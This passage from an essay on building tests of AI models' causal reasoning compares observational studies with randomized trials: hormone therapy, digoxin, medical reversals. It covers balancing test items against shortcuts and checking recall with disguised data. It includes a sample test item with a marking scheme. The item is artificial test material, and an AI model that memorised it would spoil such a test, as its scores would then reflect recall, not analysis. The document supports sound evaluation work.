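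Some groups of emulations erred in a consistent direction. The ratio of ratios was 0.89 for those based on claims data, 0.91 for major cardiovascular events and 0.76 for blood clots in the veins. The ratios compare the risk of a bad outcome, so a value below 1 makes the treatment look better than it did in the trial. With a ratio of 0.89, a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 in its trial would come out at about 0.71. Wang and colleagues call these results underestimates of the treatment effect, which is easy to misread as meaning the treatment looked worse. An examiner who uses claims data should therefore check whether a model's errors mostly make the treatment look better than it did in the trial, as the errors in the human emulations did.

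For respiratory outcomes the ratio was 1.20, which makes treatments look worse. This result comes from only five pairs, almost certainly the five asthma and lung disease trials in RCT-DUPLICATE. All five trials required patients to stop their existing treatment when they joined, which is a more likely explanation for the ratio than anything specific to respiratory disease. The result for blood clots is also uncertain, since it comes from nine pairs and its interval reaches 1.00.

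Earlier reviews also found that observational studies matched trials well on average but were unreliable individually. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Anglemyer and colleagues that found an average ratio of 1.08, with effects of similar size and direction in 68% of comparisons. Another review, on COVID-19 treatments, found that 78% of observational studies agreed with the pooled trials. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* compared the two kinds of study across 346 meta-analyses and found an average ratio of 0.95. However, the statistical conclusion about the drug differed in 37.6% of the meta-analyses, and the gap was too large to be explained by chance in 15.6%. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, also found no significant average difference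 but classed 43.2% of the individual differences as extreme.

The exception is a review by Hemkens and colleagues, which included only observational studies published before the corresponding trial. Those studies exaggerated treatment effects on mortality by 31% on average. The review had only 16 comparisons, and bad design may account for much of the gap, since the studies were not designed to emulate trials. A Swedish study of when to start kidney dialysis shows how much design can matter. Its emulation agreed with the trial, whereas conventional analyses with survivor biases reversed the result.

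The researchers in Hemkens's review also didn't know the trial results, but in the *BMJ* review, all the emulations except RCT-DUPLICATE's two predictions came after the trial had reported. Only 35% of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. Some researchers may have adjusted their analyses until the results matched the trial's, or left failed emulations unpublished. The 87% for close emulations therefore probably overestimates what people can do, and a model that reached it without knowing the trial's result would have done something harder.

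### When a mismatch isn't a mistake

Many of the emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE that failed to match their trials measured a different effect from the one the trial measured. In PLATO, patients began treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record the drugs they receive. The emulation could start only at the first prescription after discharge, so it missed the early benefit and everyone who died before discharge. IMPACT tested an inhaler for chronic lung disease, and patients had to stop their existing treatment at the start, which can cause flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care don't go through that sudden change, so the trial's hazard ratio of 0.85 and the emulation's of 1.13 measure different effects.

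Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, tried to work out how much of the disagreement such differences explain. They used the 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs that reported a pooled hazard ratio. The gaps between trials and emulations were spread 1.90 times as widely as chance alone would produce. Three features brought this down to almost exactly 1:

- Treatment began in hospital.
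- Patients had to stop an existing treatment when they joined the trial.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care didn't stay on it long enough.

The second feature alone reduced the figure to 1.26. Sorting the pairs into close and not close reduced it only to 1.72, so the broad label is less useful than the specific reasons.

This is encouraging for using trials as an answer key, because the examiner can spot all three features in advance, but it isn't conclusive. Heyard and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the three features from ten candidates after trying every combination. Hospital treatment and delayed effects each applied to only two of the 29 pairs. A similar analysis in the larger *BMJ* review explained only about 10% of the variation. That figure includes variation due to chance, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests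 that a short list of design differences won't account for every disagreement.

A trial and an analysis of medical records can also give different correct answers because their patients differ. The drug in the earlier example halves deaths among sick patients, from 20% to 10%, and does nothing for healthy ones, of whom 5% die. In a trial where 80% of patients are sick, the drug would cut deaths from 17% to 9%, a risk ratio of 0.53. In medical records where only 20% are sick, a perfect analysis would find a fall from 8% to 6%, a ratio of 0.75.

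Dahabreh and colleagues, in *Randomized trials and their observational emulations* (2022), set out what a fair comparison requires. The analyst should estimate the same quantity in two ways. The first is ordinary standardization of the records. The second takes the death rates from the trial instead:

risk from the trial = sum over groups of (death rate in the trial among members of the group who took the treatment) × (group's share of the patients in the records)

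This method reweights the trial's results to match the mix of patients in the records. In the example, reweighting gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6% with the drug and 8% without it, so the trial's ratio becomes 0.75 and the disagreement disappears.

This works only if the records have no unmeasured confounding and, within each group, people who joined the trial are comparable with people in the records. Reweighting can't correct for volunteers being fitter in some way that nobody recorded. Joining a trial also mustn't change the outcome by itself, for example through extra check-ups.

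If the two estimates still differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption has failed, but we can't tell which from the data. The records may be confounded, making the emulation wrong. Or the emulation may be right for its own patients, who differ from the trial's patients in some unrecorded way. Dahabreh and colleagues call this "somewhat sobering", so a mismatch with a trial doesn't by itself prove that the analyst made an error.

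Sometimes the patients in an emulation clearly differ from those in the trial. Two of the *BMJ* review's emulations used records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and 98.8% of their patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials. Both emulations failed on the standardized difference.

The answer key may also be wrong. RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials of rivaroxaban with almost identical designs. The hazard ratio was 0.68 in patients with clots in the leg and 1.12 in patients with clots in the lung. The emulation of the lung trial gave 0.67, which failed to match that trial but was almost identical to the leg trial's result. Both trials had wide confidence intervals, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but a model that gave the same estimate would have passed or failed depending on which trial the examiner picked.

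### Confounding that no method removed

Innocent explanations for a mismatch with trial results can be used to excuse real bias. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, describe a case in which confounding is the most likely cause. They used British primary care records, linked to hospital and death records, to emulate trials of two heart failure treatments. Beta-blockers were the positive control, because trials had shown that they save lives. Digoxin was the negative control, because its one major trial had found no effect on deaths.

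The study followed the target trial framework, with a clear time zero and a new emulated trial starting every month for five years. Each trial compared people who started the drug that month with people who didn't, and measured deaths over two years. Fan and colleagues adjusted for confounding in four ways. Three used 39 patient characteristics chosen in advance, and the fourth used a neural network trained on each patient's full medical history.

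| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Modeling both treatment and outcome | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Neural network | 1.16 | 1.44 |

Every method got both answers wrong. A drug that cuts deaths by about 30% appeared ineffective or harmful, and a drug with no effect on deaths appeared to raise them by at least 28%.

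The probable reason is confounding by indication, which arises when the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. If doctors give digoxin to patients who are getting worse, those patients will die more often even if the drug doesn't harm them. The records contained many clues to why patients were given digoxin. For example, 87% of the people who started it had an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation), compared with 34% of those who didn't. But a standard grade of how badly heart failure limits a patient was missing for over 95% of people, so no method could adjust for it.

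A simulation by Fan and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated treatments and deaths for the same patients, with a true ratio of 0.61 and five known confounders. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20, but with all five confounders available, the four methods gave estimates of 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers hid two of the confounders, the weighting estimate rose to 0.78.

The comparison was hard because it set people who started a drug against people who didn't start anything. Comparing two drugs would probably have worked better, although RCT-DUPLICATE did so and still got 1.02 for its heart failure trial, where the trial had found 0.80.

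In this case, the trial is a very good answer key for a model's causal conclusion but a poor one for its estimate. A model that got 1.29 for digoxin from these records would have matched the experts at Oxford, so it would be harsh to mark down its statistics. But it would be wrong if it then told a doctor that digoxin kills patients. A trustworthy model would have reported the estimate, pointed out that the records lacked a measure of severity, and declined to call the effect causal.

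### When a mismatch should count against a model

A trial can still be a useful answer key if the examiner chooses it carefully. These rules follow from the evidence above.

- **Use trials that the records can reproduce.** Leave out trials that started treatment in hospital, unless the records include hospital drugs. Leave out those that made patients stop an existing treatment, and those in which the benefit took longer to appear than ordinary patients stay on the drug.
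- **Have experts try first, on the same data.** They should commit to a protocol without looking at the outcomes. If they match the trial and the model doesn't, the model has probably made a mistake, and the examiner can look for it in the design or the code. If the experts miss too, the examiner shouldn't mark the model's estimate against the trial, but can still fail it for a conclusion that the trial contradicts.
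- **Use trials that are precise enough to rule out the wrong answers.** The invented trial, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.91, can fail a model that finds no effect. PRONOUNCE can't fail anybody who gives a remotely sensible answer.
- **Don't let the model set its own margin of error.** When calculating the standardized difference, the examiner can take the emulation's standard error from the experts' analysis. A model then gains nothing from a needlessly wide interval, and can lose a separate mark for it.
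- **State the estimand and align the patients.** The model should know whom the trial enrolled and whether to estimate the intention-to-treat or the per-protocol effect. If the mix of patients still differs, reweight the trial's result before grading.
- **Choose the measure before seeing the answers.** The standardized difference is the best of the four for pass or fail, since it allows for chance in both studies. The ratio of ratios belongs beside it, to show how large the error is and whether the misses lean in one direction. Significance agreement alone is too erratic.
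- **Don't fail a model on one trial.** Even a perfect analyst would miss about one in 20 on the standardized difference. The fair comparison is with the experts' success rate on the same trials, and it takes a good many trials to tell two models apart.

Matching the trial result shouldn't automatically earn full marks either, because errors in a flawed design can cancel out. RCT-DUPLICATE also tested 35 control outcomes, for which the team already knew roughly what effect the drug should have. Six came out wrong, perhaps because of confounding in some cases, but five of the six emulations involved still agreed strongly with their trials on the main result.

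## Choosing overturned findings and the control cases they need

A trial that contradicted an earlier observational study is especially useful for testing a model. The study's mistaken conclusion convinced experts, the trial supplies the correct answer, and researchers have sometimes spent years working out what went wrong. Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known case.

### Hormone therapy and the heart

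Doctors have long prescribed estrogen for hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. The Nurses' Health Study, which has sent American nurses a questionnaire every two years since 1976, reported in 1985 that women taking estrogen had only a third as many heart attacks (Taubes, 2007, *New York Times*). According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors hoped it would do more than relieve symptoms.

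In 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues published results for 70,533 of the nurses in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*. The risk of major heart disease among current hormone users was 0.61 times that of women who had never used hormones, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.71. For estrogen combined with progestin, the figure was 0.64. A 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies found a similar figure of 0.66 for the combined therapy.

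The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combined therapy against a placebo in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, most of them healthy. Its safety board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the harms exceeded the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), or 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones against 33 on placebo. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. The standardized difference between the nurses' 0.61 and the trial's 1.24 is about 5.2, above the 1.96 cutoff for agreement.

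In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing eligible women who had started estrogen plus progestin with eligible women who hadn't. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up.

People who retell this story tend to make the ending too neat. The Harvard teaching slides *Target trial emulation* put three numbers together: 0.68 from a 2006 analysis of the nurses, 1.24 from the trial and 1.42 from the reanalysis. But 1.42 covers two years and 1.24 covers the entire trial. Toh and Manson (2012), in *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data*, compared matching periods, using figures that differ slightly from the original reports:

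| | Trial | Nurses' data, analyzed like a trial |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
| After two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
| Whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
| Women 10 or more years past it | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

The reanalysis found the early harm, though the confidence interval for that estimate includes no effect. Over the whole follow-up, it found neither benefit nor harm. Chance could explain the remaining difference from the trial's result (p = 0.15).

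### How much of the error was confounding?

Women who took hormones were leaner and smoked less, so their lower risk may reflect better health to begin with. Grodstein and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 0.54 when adjusting for age alone, 0.61 after adding the main cardiac risk factors, and 0.64 after also adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise. On a log scale, the added adjustments covered about a fifth of the distance from 0.54 to the trial's 1.24.

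A second dataset supports the same conclusion. The Women's Health Initiative also followed women outside the trial, recruited from the same population. In *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, a commentary on the 2008 reanalysis, Prentice recalls that these women's hazard ratios remained well below the trial's after adjustment for confounders. When the analysts also allowed for how long ago each woman had started hormones, the observational and trial results for heart disease came within about 10% of each other. The stroke results still differed by about 30%, which Prentice takes as a sign of some remaining bias.

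Hernán and colleagues changed the question from how current users compare with never-users to how starters compare with non-starters. According to the Harvard slides, their reanalysis used the same underlying data as the 2006 analysis and adjusted for the same confounders. Changing the comparison raised the ratio from 0.68 to 0.96, a little over half the distance to 1.24 on a log scale.

The old comparison had two faults. First, most current users had already passed the risky early period before the study began counting events, as *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains. Second, and less obviously, the analysts classified women by their latest questionnaire, which missed any hormone use that began afterward. If a nurse reported in January that she had never used hormones, started them in March and had a heart attack in August, the analysts counted it among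 the never-users' heart attacks. Among women who had reported under a year of use, they found nine coronary events where the never-users' rate would have predicted about 22, whereas the trial found an 81% increase over its first year. Grodstein and colleagues did warn that they had little ability to study the first months of use.

Missing the early harm can't be the only problem, because leaving out the trial's first two years gives a ratio of 1.07, which doesn't match the old nurses' result. The ratio fell to 0.70 only from the sixth year onward. Manson and colleagues caution that this late fall may be an artifact, because hormones could already have brought on heart attacks in the most susceptible women. Random assignment doesn't prevent this kind of bias when a comparison starts years later.

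Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the gap that remained after the redesign, between 0.96 and 1.24, to length of follow-up and time since menopause. Estrogen might protect arteries that are still healthy but harm diseased ones, an idea known as the timing hypothesis. The two studies agree closely for women within ten years of menopause, but the trial didn't establish that the effect depends on timing. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a June 2026 review, still calls it a hypothesis.

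So "the study was confounded" is a poor answer to the hormone case, although some confounding probably remained. An examiner should give more credit for noticing whom the study compared. The reanalysis came out five years after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Prentice wonders whether anyone would have identified the early rise in heart disease without the trial's data.

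### Findings that failed for other reasons

A test made up of cases like hormone therapy would reward a model for learning one criticism and repeating it, so the examiner needs findings that were wrong for different reasons.

Research on statins and cancer provides a good example of a misplaced time zero. Several observational studies in the 2000s suggested that statins substantially reduced the risk of cancers including colorectal and lung, but trials then found no effect. Alaa and colleagues trace the error to a mismatch between when patients became eligible and when the analysts assigned their treatment, which produced immortal time bias. The earlier ovarian cancer example shows how large this bias can be. Researchers produced that faulty estimate on purpose as a demonstration, so it is not a historical mistake, but it is equally useful as a test item.

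Digoxin, the heart failure drug, is the example of confounding by indication. The trial came before the observational studies, so digoxin isn't strictly an overturned finding. It is still valuable because the error runs in the other direction, with observational studies making a harmless drug look deadly.

People who ate more beta-carotene, or had more of it in their blood, tended to get less lung cancer, but trials that gave smokers high-dose supplements found more lung cancer. Confounding surely played a part, but the treatments also differed, since a diet rich in vegetables is not the same as a daily pill. Vitamin E and heart disease is closer to a plain case of confounding, because, on the usual account, people who take supplements also look after themselves in other ways. Before using either case, the examiner has to pick one observational estimate and one trial that are similar enough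 to compare.

Coronary bypass surgery shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding has been overturned. In the 1990s, observational studies linked operating on a beating heart ("off-pump") with better early outcomes than stopping the heart. In one later trial, off-pump patients had 1.28 times the risk of dying within five years. Another trial, with twice as many patients, found almost no difference in a combined outcome that included death, stroke and heart attack (a ratio of 0.98). Neither long-term result contradicts a claim about early outcomes, so a model would be mistaken to declare the original studies wrong on this evidence.

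### Filtering the 396 medical reversals

Both bypass trials come from a list compiled by Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They searched JAMA and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,644 tested something doctors already did. In 396 of those 1,644 (24%), the established practice was no better than an older or lesser one, a result they call a medical reversal.

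Most of the reversals on the list are probably useless for testing causal inference from observational data, because doctors can adopt a bad practice without any observational study. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used 395 of the reversals as examples of well-supported but false claims, which suited a study of how models grade evidence.

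Of the 20 summaries that Herrera-Perez and colleagues print as examples, only one, on off-pump surgery, traces the practice to observational studies that suggested a benefit. Compression stockings for stroke patients, for example, became popular after a trial, although researchers had hardly tested them in people who had just had a stroke. Doctors gave Alzheimer's patients the antidepressants that guidelines recommend for older adults in general. Engineers designed automated chest-compression devices to avoid the fatigue that makes paramedics' compressions weaker. If nobody did an observational study of a practice, its reversal can't be used to test whether a model finds the confounding in one.

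Hormone therapy is also among the 20, but its summary doesn't mention the observational evidence on heart disease. A keyword search for "observational" would miss the most famous case on the list, so somebody has to look up the history of each practice.

"No better" is also a weaker claim than "no effect". One of the 20 is mammography from age 40, based on a trial in which screened women had 0.83 times the risk of dying of breast cancer, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.04. That interval includes a one-third reduction, so an examiner who entered "screening doesn't work" in the answer key would be overclaiming.

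Later reviews haven't settled every case either. For 53% of the reversals, Herrera-Perez and colleagues found a systematic review that confirmed the reversal. Reviews were inconclusive for another 28%, and 20% had no systematic review. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives a separate list of 64 reversals in cancer medicine, 41 of which had no meta-analysis to check them against.

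A reversal belongs in the test only if it passes these checks:

- Before the trial reported, a published observational study had estimated the effect of roughly the same treatment on the same outcome.
- The trial's confidence interval excludes that estimate, and later trials don't contradict the result.
- Researchers have some evidence about what went wrong, beyond the remark that observational studies can be confounded.
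- No other item uses the same practice. Off-pump surgery takes up two of the 20 examples, so the full list presumably contains other duplicates.

If one or two in every 20 survived, the catalogue would supply about 20 to 40 items. This is a rough guess, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues picked the 20 for variety rather than at random.

### A model that always objects

Suppose an examiner collects 40 overturned findings and asks a model to read each observational study and judge whether the reported effect is real. A model that answers "not causal" every time, without reading the studies, scores 100%.

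A model that doubts every finding scores 100% on a test of 40 overturned findings, but only 50% once the test also includes 40 findings that trials confirmed. The two groups also need a similar mix of benefits and harms. Famous overturned findings are mostly treatments that seemed to help and didn't, so if the confirmed findings are mostly side effects, a model can get most answers right by rejecting every claimed benefit and accepting every claimed harm.

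| Test | Always says "not causal" | Always believes the study | Believes harms, doubts benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 overturned benefits | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, plus 40 confirmed harms | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 40 overturned and 40 confirmed, each half benefits and half harms | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same, plus 20 real effects that studies missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The same, plus 20 correct findings of no effect | 50% | 50% | 50% |

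The 20 missed effects test whether a model treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety. The last row is included because the missed effects alone would let a model take another shortcut, assuming that every study with a null result had missed an effect.

If the overturned findings are all about vitamins and the confirmed ones are all about prescription drugs, the model can tell them apart by topic alone. Year of publication, size of effect and the journal's prestige could also give the answer away. The examiner should match the groups on these features as far as possible, then check whether a simple rule based on any of them beats 50%. With 120 items, guessing would usually score between 41% and 59%, so a score of 57% is little evidence that a model can do better than guess.

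This even mix is deliberately artificial. Trials agree with carefully designed emulations far more than half the time, so a model that rejected half of all observational findings in ordinary use would discard a lot of good evidence.

### Where the controls can come from

The paper whose heart disease finding was overturned also contains a good control. Grodstein and colleagues found that women taking estrogen plus progestin had 1.45 times the risk of stroke, and the Women's Health Initiative later found 1.41. The stroke analysis used the same data, drug and comparison with never-users as the heart disease analysis, so a model that dismisses the whole paper as confounded will get the stroke result wrong. Venous blood clots are a similar control. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies and found a raised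 risk in both, 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies.

These are both harms, so the test also needs confirmed benefits. RCT-DUPLICATE includes some, such as the benefit of the diabetes drug in LEADER. RCT-DUPLICATE also correctly predicted the result of CAROLINA, which can serve as a correct finding of no effect.

The effect of beta-blockers in the British heart failure records is one of the best examples of a real effect that observational data missed. Another is the early rise in heart disease with hormone therapy, which the nurses' study missed. Its 2000 analysis found a lower risk instead, with a relative risk of 0.40 for women who had used hormones for less than a year.

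The examiner also needs pairs of results that look contradictory but answer different questions. One pair is two results both from the Women's Health Initiative. Its ratio for heart disease was 1.24 when the researchers compared women by assigned treatment, and 1.50 when they stopped counting women six months after they went off their pills or started other hormones. Another pair comes from IMPACT, the inhaler trial that made patients stop their existing treatment, and its emulation. For each pair, the model should state what each number measures and which would matter to a particular patient, without declaring either wrong.

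*Results of Observational Studies* (Tai, Grey and Bolland, 2014) could help an examiner find more pairs. Tai and colleagues went through 1,053 abstracts from the Nurses' Health Study and compared its findings on breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis with trials. They counted a pair as concordant if the effect sizes differed by no more than 0.15. That rule doesn't account for chance, so the examiner would still have to apply the standardized difference, but the search for matching trials, which is most of the work, is already done.

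Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015), in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*, made an unusually clean comparison of randomized and observational results within one trial of calcium and vitamin D. The trial let its 36,282 women keep taking their own supplements. The researchers could therefore compare the trial supplements with placebo among women who took none of their own, and, within the placebo group, compare women who bought supplements with women who didn't. Recruitment, follow-up and outcome checks were the same in both analyses, so differences in these can't explain a mismatch between the results. But the women who bought supplements may have been taking them for years, so the problem of current users remains.

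Alaa and colleagues' demonstrations with GPT-4 resembled a very small version of this test. They included something close to a control, a graph from Paxlovid's randomized trial that the researchers told the model was observational. GPT-4 recognized from the placebo group that the graph came from a trial, which shows how easily details in a control can reveal what it is. The demonstrations produced no score to compare with other models.

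### A sample item

The hormone case is a convenient worked example, but it will be in current models' training data, so a real test would need less familiar or disguised cases.

The model gets a one-page description of the 2000 analysis without its title, authors or conclusions. The page explains that nurses filled in a questionnaire every two years, that the analysts classified each woman by her answer at the start of the period, and that they adjusted for age, weight, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, age at menopause and family history. It adds that adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise as well made little difference, and then gives the results:

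| Hormone use | Years of follow-up | Heart disease cases | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 358,125 | 662 | 1.00 |
| Current | 265,203 | 259 | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) |
| Current, under one year | 20,091 | 9 | 0.40 (0.21–0.77) |

According to a note, the relative risk among users of estrogen plus progestin was 0.64 for heart disease and 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92) for stroke.

The question describes a healthy 63-year-old, 12 years past menopause, who has never taken hormones. She asks whether starting estrogen plus progestin would lower her risk of heart disease over the next five years, and how it would affect her risk of stroke. The question doesn't mention bias. The model has to answer her from this study, explain how far she can rely on it, and predict what a randomized trial would find. The question uses a 63-year-old because, for a woman of 51, a model could cite the timing hypothesis to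 defend a prediction of benefit, and the trial included too few women in that age group to prove the prediction wrong.

| What earns marks | Marks |
|---|---|
| Notices that the study compares current users with never-users, while the woman is asking about starting | 2 |
| Works out from the two-year questionnaires that heart attacks soon after starting would be missing from the users' total | 3 |
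| Concludes that this makes hormones look safer than they are | 1 |
| Names a plausible difference between users and non-users that the analysts didn't adjust for, such as income | 1 |
| Doesn't promise protection for the heart, and explains why | 2 |
| Takes the stroke result seriously, with a reason | 1 |

On the heart question, the examiner should accept "this study can't tell you", "probably no benefit" or "there may be an early risk". The trial's confidence interval started at 1.00, or at 0.97 after a correction for repeated interim checks, so the examiner can require answers to say that hormones didn't protect women's hearts, but not that they caused harm overall. A prediction of no effect or a modest increase in risk passes. An answer that tells the woman to start hormones to protect her heart fails the item, even if it lists every limitation first. An answer that says "This study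 proves that hormones cause heart attacks" loses the two marks for the conclusion.

The mark for stroke is the hardest to earn by reciting a stock criticism. If hormone users were healthier than non-users, or if the study missed early events, hormones would tend to look safer, so neither problem explains a raised risk well. A model that understands the flaw should therefore trust the stroke warning more than the heart benefit, even though both come from the same table.

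A companion item keeps the same woman and question but uses the 2008 design, which compares women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. The hazard ratios for heart disease are 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) overall. A good answer is that the data show no sign of protection and some sign of early harm, but can't confirm the harm. Unmeasured confounding is still a fair objection. The objection about current users no longer applies, and a model that raises it anyway loses marks because it has recognized the topic without reading the study.

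## Checking that the model analyses the data and does not recall the answer

A model that correctly explains why a finding was overturned may have spotted the flaw in the study, or it may remember what was later written about it. For example, any current model can explain why hormone therapy failed to protect women's hearts. The Women's Health Initiative published its results more than 20 years ago, and textbooks, lecture slides and newspapers have covered them ever since. Most overturned findings with an agreed explanation are also well known, because researchers rarely spend years working out what went wrong with an obscure one.

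People most need an observational analysis of a drug when no trial has tested it, and recall helps a model much less in that case. An examiner therefore has to find out how much of a model's score comes from recall.

### Graphs that models know by heart

Some of the clearest evidence of recall comes from causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers often test a model by giving it a list of variables and asking for the arrows, and many take their graphs from BNLearn, a public collection that dates back to the 1990s.

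In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the name of a graph and part of its contents, then asked for the rest. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and invented items. For Asia, a small graph about lung disease, GPT-4 scored 0.75 on the variables from the name alone, 0.91 after seeing a quarter of them and 1.00 after seeing half. When it saw all the variables but none of the arrows, it filled in every arrow correctly. On each of four newer graphs, it scored zero on the same arrow test.

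Naming a graph's variables correctly is better evidence that a model has memorised the graph than drawing its arrows correctly. A model can infer the arrow from smoking to lung cancer from general medical knowledge, but it can't infer from that knowledge which variables someone chose to include in the graph called Asia.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a model has never seen a graph. On a BNLearn graph called Child, GPT-4 listed the variables perfectly from the name alone but scored 0.11 when given a quarter of them to start from.

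Srivastava and colleagues also tried a method that builds a whole graph by questioning a model, without using any data. It scored 0.93 on the Asia graph and 0.54 on a newer graph about Alzheimer's disease. The model's inability to recall the newer graph probably explains only part of that drop. The Alzheimer's graph was also a harder target because the five experts behind it disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. The 0.93 is still alarming because a method that ignores the data could be mistaken for one that had learned from it.

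Models newer than GPT-4 can also recall these graphs. In an August 2026 audit, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Gemma-4-31B named all seven variables of one well-known graph and Qwen3-32B named six. On a graph with 15 variables, Gemma-4-31B named only nine. The audit's rule for flagging a model was too lenient in one respect. Llama-3.1-70B also named all seven variables of the smaller graph, but the audit did not flag it because it listed three extra ones.

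An examiner can run a similar check on a published study by withholding the data and asking the model for the result. A correct answer would then have to come from memory or a good guess.

That check covers what a model learned in training, but not what it reads during the test. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models reanalyze data from 180 studies. In the main analysis, the models had the full paper and were told not to copy its statistics. Across 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalyzed, Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects and only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have followed the paper's own analysis closely. It clearly wasn't copying wholesale, because its estimate was within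 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in just 24% of studies. Even so, an examiner should keep the published result out of the materials.

### The job-training data in disguise

The best worked example of a recall check uses data that statisticians have argued over for 40 years. The National Supported Work Demonstration, an American experiment, found that job training raised people's 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used it to test whether observational methods could reproduce an experimental result. Researchers who repeat his test replace the experiment's control group with people from one of two national surveys, the PSID or the CPS.

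A naive comparison gives a badly wrong estimate of the training's effect. The trainees earned $15,205 less than the people in the PSID and $8,498 less than those in the CPS. These gaps arose because the trainees had struggled to find work, while the surveys cover the general population.

A model that reports $1,794 has therefore either made a difficult adjustment well or remembered one of the best-known numbers in the field. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, the Netflix team disguised the data to tell these apart. They resampled the original records at random, so that some people appeared twice and others not at all, and renamed the columns. Then they raised or lowered every trainee's earnings by a fixed amount.

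Adding $1,000 to every trainee's earnings raises the true effect of training by $1,000, regardless of confounding. The team used shifts of up to twice the original effect in either direction, so the true effect could range from a loss of $1,794 to a gain of $5,382. They plotted the model's estimates against the shifts. The slope of this plot is 0 if the model gives $1,794 every time and 1 if its estimates change dollar for dollar with the data.

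The slope was about 0.8, and the estimates almost never fell very close to $1,794. The model was therefore mostly responding to the data, though not necessarily analysing them correctly. The table shows what four imaginary models would answer at the two extremes, using the PSID comparison and ignoring chance error.

| What the model does | Truth is −$1,794 | Truth is $5,382 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
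| Recites the published answer | $1,794 | $1,794 | 0 |
| Subtracts one raw average from the other | −$18,793 | −$11,617 | 1 |
| Adjusts perfectly | −$1,794 | $5,382 | 1 |
| Averages the right answer with the remembered one, 80 to 20 | −$1,076 | $4,664 | 0.8 |

The second model has a slope of 1 even though its answer is useless, because the shift moves a biased estimate just as far as an unbiased one. The fourth has the slope that the Netflix team found, so that result could come from a partial pull toward the remembered number. It could also have another cause, since a model that dropped unusually high earners, for example, could have a slope below 1 too.

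The test also doesn't catch a model that recognizes the data and remembers how to analyze them. Economists have written at length about which adjustments work on the job-training data, and a model could still recognize the dataset under new column names from its pattern of very low earnings before training. The team also reported the slope at only one level of support, in which the model received the whole dataset in its prompt and couldn't run code.

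### How much support the model needed

The Netflix team wanted to know how much help a model needs to get the answer right, so they compared five levels of support:

1. The analysis plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file.
2. The plan, with the full dataset pasted into the prompt.
3. The ability to write and run code, with a free choice of method.
4. The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, which predicts both treatment and outcome from people's other characteristics.
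5. The team's own tool, oci-agent, which runs a prepared analysis with standard checks.

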